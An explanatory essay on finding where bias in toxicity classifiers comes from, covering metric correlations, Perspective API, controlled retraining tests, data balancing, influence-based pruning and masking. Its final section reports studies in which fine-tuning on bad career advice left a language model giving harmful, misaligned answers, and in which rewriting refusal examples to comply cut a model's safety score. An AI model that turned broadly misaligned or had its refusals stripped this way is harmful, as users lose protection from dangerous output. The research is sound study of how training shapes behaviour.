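Measuring the bias of a base model directly would take less work than training four classifiers. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) checked whether this works for word vectors. They compared the errors of systems built on the vectors with the vectors' scores on WEAT, a test of whether one set of words lies closer than another to, say, male words. They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and many comparisons showed no correlation or a negative one.

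Later studies traced some of this to mismatched measurements. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation vanished when the researchers measured the base model's bias on a different data set from the one they used for the task. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated Goldfarb-Tarrant's analysis with both tests measuring the same bias. This time it found moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still little or none for hate speech detection. So a clean result on WEAT doesn't rule out pretraining as the source of a skew in a toxicity classifier, because the test may not cover the association that matters.

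Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further pretrained copies of RoBERTa on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit, after filtering out likely hate speech. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same labelled data, so any consistent difference between the classifiers had to come from the added text.

Overall performance at detecting hate speech barely changed, with balanced accuracy between 88.3% and 88.8%, but the models differed in how well they detected hate against particular groups. For hate against Black people, the two left-leaning models both scored about 89.9, and the right-leaning ones 88.8 and 88.0. For hate against white people, the left-leaning models scored 86.2 and 85.1, and the right-leaning ones 86.4 and 86.9. Feng and colleagues also say that right-leaning models tended to do better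 on hate against men, but in their results one right-leaning model scored highest of the four, at 86.9, and the other lowest, at 83.7. Gaps of a point or two could partly be chance, although the left-leaning models did better on hate against most of the minority groups.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues had over 76,000 labelled examples that covered all the groups, and pretraining changed the results by only a point or two. Steed and colleagues saw the full effect of pretraining when the fine-tuning data did not cover the terms. Pretraining probably matters most where labelled data are scarce, so it is a plausible source of bias for a rare word such as "bisexual" in the Wikipedia set.

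Reducing bias in the base model can also reduce it in classifiers later fine-tuned from that model. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first trained a model on one or more tasks with a penalty for bias, then fine-tuned it on a new task without the penalty, and found that this could reduce bias on the new task. Training with the penalty changes the network much more than editing its word representations does, which may be why it worked better than Steed's attempt.

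These networks are small by the standards of 2026, so the balance between the two sources may differ in current models. The test still applies, including to reward models, classifiers that score a language model's answers during its training. They usually start from a pretrained language model and learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. If a reward model gives lower scores to answers in AAE, a developer can train two base models on the same choices, then train both again on choices by people who know the dialect.

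### Prompted models and closed services

An outsider who prompts a commercial language model can't choose its base model or training data, but can change the input. Identity swaps still work, as in Wang and Song's test of four language models. So does a version of the dialect experiment in which the tester adds the writer's likely dialect to the prompt and checks whether the verdict changes. These tests show what the model responds to, but the response could come from pretraining, later training on human ratings, or hidden instructions added by the provider. If the developer of an open model has released both the pretrained and finished versions, an outsider can give both the same sentences to see whether the skew was there before the later training.

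Outside researchers have measured bias in Perspective but have not been able to trace it to the training data. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers have shown that it overrates the toxicity of AAE, reclaimed slurs and German text. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues call the disparities "measurable but not explicable", because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were or where all the texts came from, so nobody outside could run the relabelling test.

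Measurements of Perspective are hard to compare over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without labelling the versions. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that "I am a man" scored 0.20 and "I am a woman" 0.42 in August 2017, and that the service had improved greatly three years later. Outsiders couldn't tell what had caused the change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Comparisons between two groups should therefore use scores from the same day. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation doesn't mention. An identity swap beyond that point would leave the score unchanged, however biased the model was.

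Jigsaw stopped considering new requests for access to Perspective in February, and nobody will be able to score a new sentence after the service shuts down on December 31, 2026. To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. The release contains record numbers instead of the texts, so users have to get the texts from the original sources, and some posts may have disappeared. Researchers will still be able to compare scores between groups of real comments, but they will be able to test identity swaps only where the archive contains both versions of a sentence.

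For tracing errors, the replacements differ mainly in what is public. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on three data sets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. A developer can search those comments, count words and retrain the model, although it also reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is closed, and OpenAI can change the model without notice while keeping its name. Users can download Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and supply their own definition of harmful text, so part of any bias may come from their wording.

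Perspective's errors will also outlast it, because other systems learned from its scores. Some researchers used the scores as labels for training new classifiers, and *Toxic Bias* (2023) describes a hate speech classifier that takes them as inputs. In such cases, relabelling a sample by hand shows how much of the skew came from Perspective's scores. Google, DeepMind and others also used Perspective to remove supposedly toxic text from pretraining data. This filtering would have removed too much AAE and too much writing by and about LGBTQIA+ people, so a language model trained on the remaining data may handle both badly.

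A few developers publish their models' pretraining text, which lets people search for every passage containing a given word. They can then check whether "bisexual" mostly appears near insults, which no test of the model's outputs can show. Pretraining text has no toxicity labels, so someone has to read a random sample of a few hundred passages to estimate what share are toxic. An existing toxicity classifier could label the sample faster, but if it overrates the toxicity of passages containing the word, the sample will look skewed even if it isn't. The search also covers only the text left after filtering. To find out whether a filter removed the harmless uses of a word, a developer has to count the word in the text from both before and after filtering.

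## Confirming a cause by changing the data and retraining

Word counts, influence scores and relabelled samples can point to the likely source of a skew, but each leaves open other explanations, such as the comments' length or swear words. Retraining is the strongest test because the developer chooses what differs between two models. If, apart from chance, the models differ only in whether they were trained on the suspected comments, then a consistent difference in their predictions comes from those comments.

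Most text classifiers are small enough to retrain repeatedly. In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022), fine-tuning BERT on the Wikipedia comments took a little over an hour on one graphics processor. At that speed, ten runs each on the original data, a changed version and a control would take about a day and a half.

### Planning the test

The developer should write down the expected result before training. A test set with 50 identity terms produces 50 false positive rates, and a few will fall by chance after any change to the data. For the Wikipedia data, the prediction might be that adding harmless comments with "gay" will lower the false positive rate for new comments with the word by at least ten percentage points and barely change it for other comments.

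The two models should differ only in the suspected data. Both should start from the same pretrained model and train with the same settings for the same number of steps. Removing comments would normally reduce the number of steps, but the developer can make up the difference by repeating some of the remaining comments. If the change shifts all the scores, the developer should adjust the thresholds so that both models flag the same share of harmless comments overall. Otherwise, a lower false positive rate for "gay" may only mean that the new model flags fewer comments of every kind.

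The control changes the same amount of other data, as Dixon and colleagues did by adding random article passages. This other data should resemble the suspected data in everything but the suspected feature. If the test removes 498 toxic comments containing the word "gay", removing 498 comments at random is a poor control because only about 48 of them would be toxic. Removing 498 other toxic comments of similar length is better.

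A retraining test without a control can be misleading. Panda and colleagues trained BERT to predict people's occupations from their biographies and measured how much its accuracy differed between men and women in each occupation. When they masked the pronouns in the training texts, the typical gap fell from 0.145 to 0.103. When they instead masked 30% of all words at random, it fell to 0.110, so masking random words produced most of the same reduction. The control wasn't a close match, though, because it masked far more words.

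The number of runs depends on how much the result varies by chance:

runs per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the predicted change. If the false positive rate for "gay" varies by five percentage points between runs, detecting a fall of ten points takes about four runs per version, and a fall of five points takes 16. A few extra runs are advisable when the number is small, because the standard deviation is then uncertain. The runs should vary both the random starting weights and the order of the examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) combined four random starts with three orders, training 12 models for each version of their data.

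The test also has to measure accuracy, not only the skew. A classifier that passes every comment containing "gay" has no false positives for the word, but it also misses every insult in those comments. The developer should therefore report the false negative rate for the same word, along with performance on ordinary comments.

### Choosing what to change

Each way of changing the data tests a different explanation:

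| Change | In the case of "gay" | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Add harmless comments with the word | The data contained too few harmless examples |
| Remove | Remove toxic comments with the word | Those comments taught the model the link |
| Relabel | Correct the labels that new raters reject | The first raters made mistakes |
| Reweight | Count toxic comments with the word less and harmless ones more | The ratio matters, whatever the amount or style of text |
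| Mask | Replace the word with a blank | The model learned from seeing the word itself in this data |

Adding is the usual repair for an imbalance. The number of harmless comments needed to bring the word down to a base rate p is:

harmless comments to add = toxic × (1 − p) / p − harmless already there

Of the 868 comments with "gay", 498 are toxic and 370 are harmless. To lower their toxic share to the base rate of 9.6%, the developer would need to add 498 × 0.904 / 0.096 − 370, or about 4,320, harmless comments with the word. These additions would also lower the base rate slightly. Matching the toxic share of comments without the word, which is 9.36%, would take about 4,450.

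A smaller addition is enough for a first test:

| Harmless comments added | Toxic share of comments with "gay" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% |
| 500 | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 26.7% |
| 2,000 | 17.4% |
| 4,320 | 9.6% |

The first 500 added comments produce over two fifths of the total fall in the toxic share. If that share causes the skew, the false positive rate should also drop steeply at first and then level off. An unrelated side effect of the new text would be unlikely to follow the same curve, so training a classifier at each step is a stricter test than comparing only the first and last rows.

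Removing toxic comments can reach the same ratio without new text, but only 39 of the 498 could stay, leaving the classifier very few examples of real insults containing the word. Removing all 498 would overcorrect, because the word would then appear only in harmless comments and could become a sign of harmlessness. Reweighting avoids both problems, although a handful of comments with large weights can make training less stable.

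The expected size of the change also differs. Suppose new raters reject enough labels to lower the toxic share from 57.4% to 35.7%, as in the earlier relabelling example. Correcting those labels should then remove a little under half of the skew. If the whole skew disappears, the prediction was wrong, and the developer should look for another difference between the two versions.

Adding harmless examples of a word can counteract an association from pretraining, so a successful repair does not prove that the added data corrected the original cause. Deleting comments tests the origin more directly because it cannot teach the model new uses of the word.

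### The dispute over balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky object to balancing as a general way of cleaning data. They argue that it leaves links between combinations of words in place. They also describe an arms race in which developers of tests for language models filter out examples that current models solve easily, and stronger models then find subtler patterns in the rest. On SWAG, a test of common sense, accuracy rose from 59% at release to 86% in the same year.

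They also think many of the links are worth learning. A reader who knows that people are usually happy to receive a gift can interpret a sentence that doesn't mention anyone's feelings. A model without such default assumptions would understand less. The researchers would rather give models more examples of negation, sarcasm and humour, and let them decline to answer when the text is ambiguous. They gave a sentiment classifier one ambiguous sentence, in which a film had, to the writer's great surprise, turned out differently than expected. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't indicate whether the surprise was pleasant.

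But they make an exception for social biases, accepting that developers have good reason to stop a model from learning the link. They still consider balancing a limited tool there. This leaves little disagreement about the word "gay", since a retraining test needs to change only one link, not remove every link from the data set.

The pizza example from Eisenstein shows why removing the link between one word and a label can leave other links in place. A developer can balance the reviews of each food so that half are positive, but "delicious" will still predict a positive review because of its meaning.

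Joshi and colleagues add that if a word sometimes determines the correct label, as "gay" does in some insults, it doesn't suit the task to balance the word perfectly or require the model to ignore it. A developer who brings the word down to the base rate should therefore check that the classifier still catches those insults.

A later analysis sets out when balancing works. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define a balanced data set as one that gives each example this weight:

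weight = P(label) × P(feature) / P(label and feature together)

A toxic comment containing "gay" has a weight of 0.17, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues that reweighted the Wikipedia comments. Schrouff and colleagues tested the approach on Amazon reviews, where BERT predicted whether readers found a review helpful. They planted a cue by adding one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the" and "my", so that the choice of ending correlated with the label.

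On test reviews whose endings were not tied to their labels, a model trained on the skewed data was right 55.8% of the time overall and 9.2% of the time on the combination of label and ending it handled worst. A model trained on balanced data was right 58.3% and 39.9% of the time. Schrouff and colleagues nevertheless report a large drop in performance, because the first model was right on 65.8% of skewed reviews and the balanced model on only 57.4% of balanced reviews. Part of that difference must come from the cue, which helped only on the skewed reviews. When both models were tested on the same reviews, the balanced one did slightly better overall.

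Schrouff and colleagues produced clearer failures of balancing with pictures of digits. In one experiment, they balanced the colour of some added noise but left a green cross that was also linked to the label, and the model remained less accurate for some groups of pictures than for others. Comment length could have the same effect as the green cross in the Wikipedia data, which is why Dixon and colleagues balanced each term within bands of length. In another experiment, the colour depended on both the digit and a hidden factor, and balancing on the hidden factor left accuracy at zero for the worst-served group. Balancing can't separate two influences that act through the same feature. In that case, they suggest that a penalty during training can work better.

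### Removing the examples that hurt a group

A developer can remove the training examples estimated to harm fairness most, instead of every comment with a certain word. Sattigeri and colleagues did this for toxicity classifiers built on BERT. For a linear classifier on top of an unchanged BERT network, the gap in equality of odds between comments mentioning Muslims and the rest fell from 0.314 to 0.125. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments, rose from 57.3% to 58.6%.

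Guessing would score 50%, so neither classifier was much use for moderation. The researchers also only estimated the effect of dropping the comments, without retraining the classifier. They chose the number of examples to drop that gave the smallest gap on validation data, and compared the method with a fairness penalty rather than with dropping random comments. The figures are therefore better evidence that the repair works than that the dropped comments caused the gap.

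Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024), did retrain. They used TRAK to estimate each training example's effect on correct answers, averaged the effects for each group g, and combined them:

score of example i = Σ e^(loss of g) × (effect of i on g) / Σ e^(loss of g)

Groups that the model serves badly have a high loss and get more weight. The researchers removed every example with a negative score and trained a new model. The table gives the accuracy for the worst-served group on a text task (judging sentence pairs) and an image task (judging people's ages from photographs).

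| Training data | Sentence pairs | Ages |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67.2% | 56.7% |
| Groups balanced by weighting | 68.4% | 75.6% |
| Groups balanced by leaving examples out | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Examples with negative scores removed | 76.0% | 75.6% |

Balancing the group sizes hardly helped on the sentence pairs, so unequal sizes were probably not the main problem there. Removing selected examples raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points. For the photographs, Jain and colleagues also plotted the effect of removing the same number of examples at random, which was much smaller. Running that comparison on the sentence pairs would better test whether the selected examples caused the problem.

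Retraining on filtered data may not improve a model much. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* reports that filtering a reward model's training data by influence and then retraining raised accuracy by only 1.5%.

A better overall score can also hide a worse skew. Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*, pruned a set of 9,541 texts, 1,269 of them sexist, by how hard each was for a classifier to learn. One of their measures is the distance between the model's probabilities p and the correct label y early in training:

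difficulty = √( Σ (p − y)² )

A harmless text given a 0.82 probability of sexism scores 1.16, and one given a probability of 0.10 scores 0.14. The researchers removed the hardest or easiest texts, retrained BERT five times and compared the results with those from removing texts at random. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sexist and harmless texts, on held-out texts from the same source and on two other collections.

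| Share removed | Same source | EXIST | EDOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 |
| 30% at random | 63.6 | 36.6 | 48.5 |
| Hardest 30% of each label | 76.6 | 52.8 | 59.3 |
| Easiest 30% of each label | 52.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |

Removing hard texts gave clearly better results than removing random ones. Removing easy texts ruined the classifier, which scored 43.0 on EDOS, the same as a program that labels every text harmless.

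However, the hardest harmless texts were often sexist statements that people had edited just enough to make them harmless, keeping the gendered words. These texts resemble harmless comments with "gay", the examples that the Wikipedia classifier needed most. Deleting them may improve the average score but make the model flag more harmless texts about women. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues did not measure differences between groups and leave fairness measures to future work. On HateCheck's statements about women, the improvements were too small to distinguish from chance.

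### When masking the word changes nothing

Panda and colleagues tested whether hiding identity terms during training stops a classifier from flagging harmless comments because they contain a word such as "gay". They trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments with 50 identity terms masked, then tested it on about 89,000 template sentences in which the terms were visible.

They suspected that other words might stand in for the masked terms, so they also searched for words that often appeared in the same sentences or comments. Their measure was PMI divided by its largest possible value:

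normalised PMI = PMI(word, term) / −log p(word, term)

It is 1 for two words that always appear together and 0 for words that appear together only as often as they would by chance. The false positive rate in the table is an average over all the terms and five training runs.

| Words masked in training | Mean false positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 95.9% |
| 30% of all words, at random | 7.7% | 96.0% |
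| Identity terms | 7.7% | 95.8% |
| Identity terms, plus related words in comments that name the group | 3.8% | 96.5% |
| Identity terms, plus related words in all comments | 1.8% | 96.6% |

Masking the terms alone had no measurable effect. The ordinary model flagged nearly every harmless template containing "gay", and masking the word in training did not lower that rate. Masking the related words everywhere lowered it to 38% according to the paper's text, or about 18% according to a figure caption. On real comments, the mean rate over identity terms fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 98.4% to 98.1%.

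Panda and colleagues attribute this to BERT's pretraining, in which it learns to predict hidden words from the words around them. This leads it to associate "gay" with the words that often appear near it. If fine-tuning then teaches the classifier to treat those words as signs of abuse, it may treat "gay" the same way, even though it never saw "gay" in a labelled comment. The results for the two ways of masking related words fit this explanation. Masking them only in comments that named the group left the rate for "gay" high, so the other comments containing those words must have contributed too.

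A simpler explanation for part of the improvement is that the classifier may have become less inclined to flag anything. The words most closely tied to "gay" included slurs, "sucks" and "die", and hiding them throughout the data removes ordinary evidence of abuse. Accuracy on the templates rose, so the classifier had not simply stopped detecting toxic comments. But random masking doesn't control for the loss of insults in particular. A closer control would mask equally toxic words that seldom appear near identity terms.

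A developer who had tried only the third version in the table might have concluded that the word "gay" in the labelled comments did not contribute to the errors. That could be wrong, because Steed and colleagues found with the same data that the comments and the pretraining could each produce much of the skew without the other. If a repair fails, the next step is to remove the suspected sources together and check whether the skew disappears.

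### Evidence from language models

In several tests from 2026, removing influential data had less effect than researchers had expected. These tests used language models that generate text, not classifiers, and the training examples were questions or instructions with model answers. The same reasoning about overlapping sources applies to classifiers, but the effects may differ in size.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee looked for the examples that had taught a model habits such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked about 25,000 training examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most habits, this worked no better than removing random examples. Even removing the bold type from the training answers did not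 reduce how often the model used it.

Training on coding problems alone also produced many of the same habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned in an earlier stage of training to behave like an assistant, and that almost any examples of an assistant's answers brought out this behavior. Their attribution methods had worked better in a trial that mixed harmful financial advice into ordinary conversations, so faulty code probably didn't cause the failure. Refusing requests depended more on particular examples than the other habits did.

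Paulo and colleagues had more success with a model they fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. After fine-tuning, 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The influence scores were therefore predictive, but removing the most influential examples still left the model badly misaligned.

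Training on a random 5% of the advice, about 295 examples, produced a slightly higher rate than training on all of it. A developer could have deleted 95% of the data at random, seen no improvement, and wrongly ruled out the data as the cause. The toy toxicity classifier is a less extreme case, but removing half of the toxic comments with "gay" still leaves its score at 40%, four times the base rate. A removal test should therefore include a run that removes all the suspected examples.

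Rewriting training examples can have a larger effect than deleting them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 2.5% of the training examples by influence for each of four open language models. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. All versions of a model saw the examples in the same order. When the goal was for a model to admit more often that it couldn't answer, deletion and extra weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, while rewriting had strong effects in the intended direction.

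They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's safety score on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests. The unchanged model scored 84.1%. The influential examples here are those that should have encouraged refusal.

| Change | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 41.6% | 63.1% |

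Deleting influential examples lowered the score less than deleting random ones, but rewriting influential examples lowered it twice as much as rewriting random ones. The examples with high influence scores therefore mattered in some way. The advantage varied, though, and on another set of harmful requests the score was 33.4% after rewriting influential examples and 34.6% after rewriting random ones.

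Changing a classifier's training label is the closest equivalent to rewriting an answer. If deleting 498 toxic comments has little effect, a developer could relabel them as harmless and retrain to see whether the classifier responds to them at all. But a strong response would be weak evidence of where the skew came from, because false labels on insults would teach the classifier something new, as each rewritten answer did for the model in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The false labels would also teach the classifier to accept abuse, so the retrained model is suitable only for the test.

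Putting the suspected data back gives better evidence of the skew's origin than removing it. When Rosser and Lee took the set of coding problems and added the examples that had scored highest for refusal, refusals returned. A developer could similarly start with a version of the classifier that no longer has the skew, add only the suspected comments to its training data, and compare the result with that of adding the same number of other toxic comments. If the false positives for "gay" return only with the suspected comments, those comments are enough to produce the skew in that model, even if another source could have produced it too.
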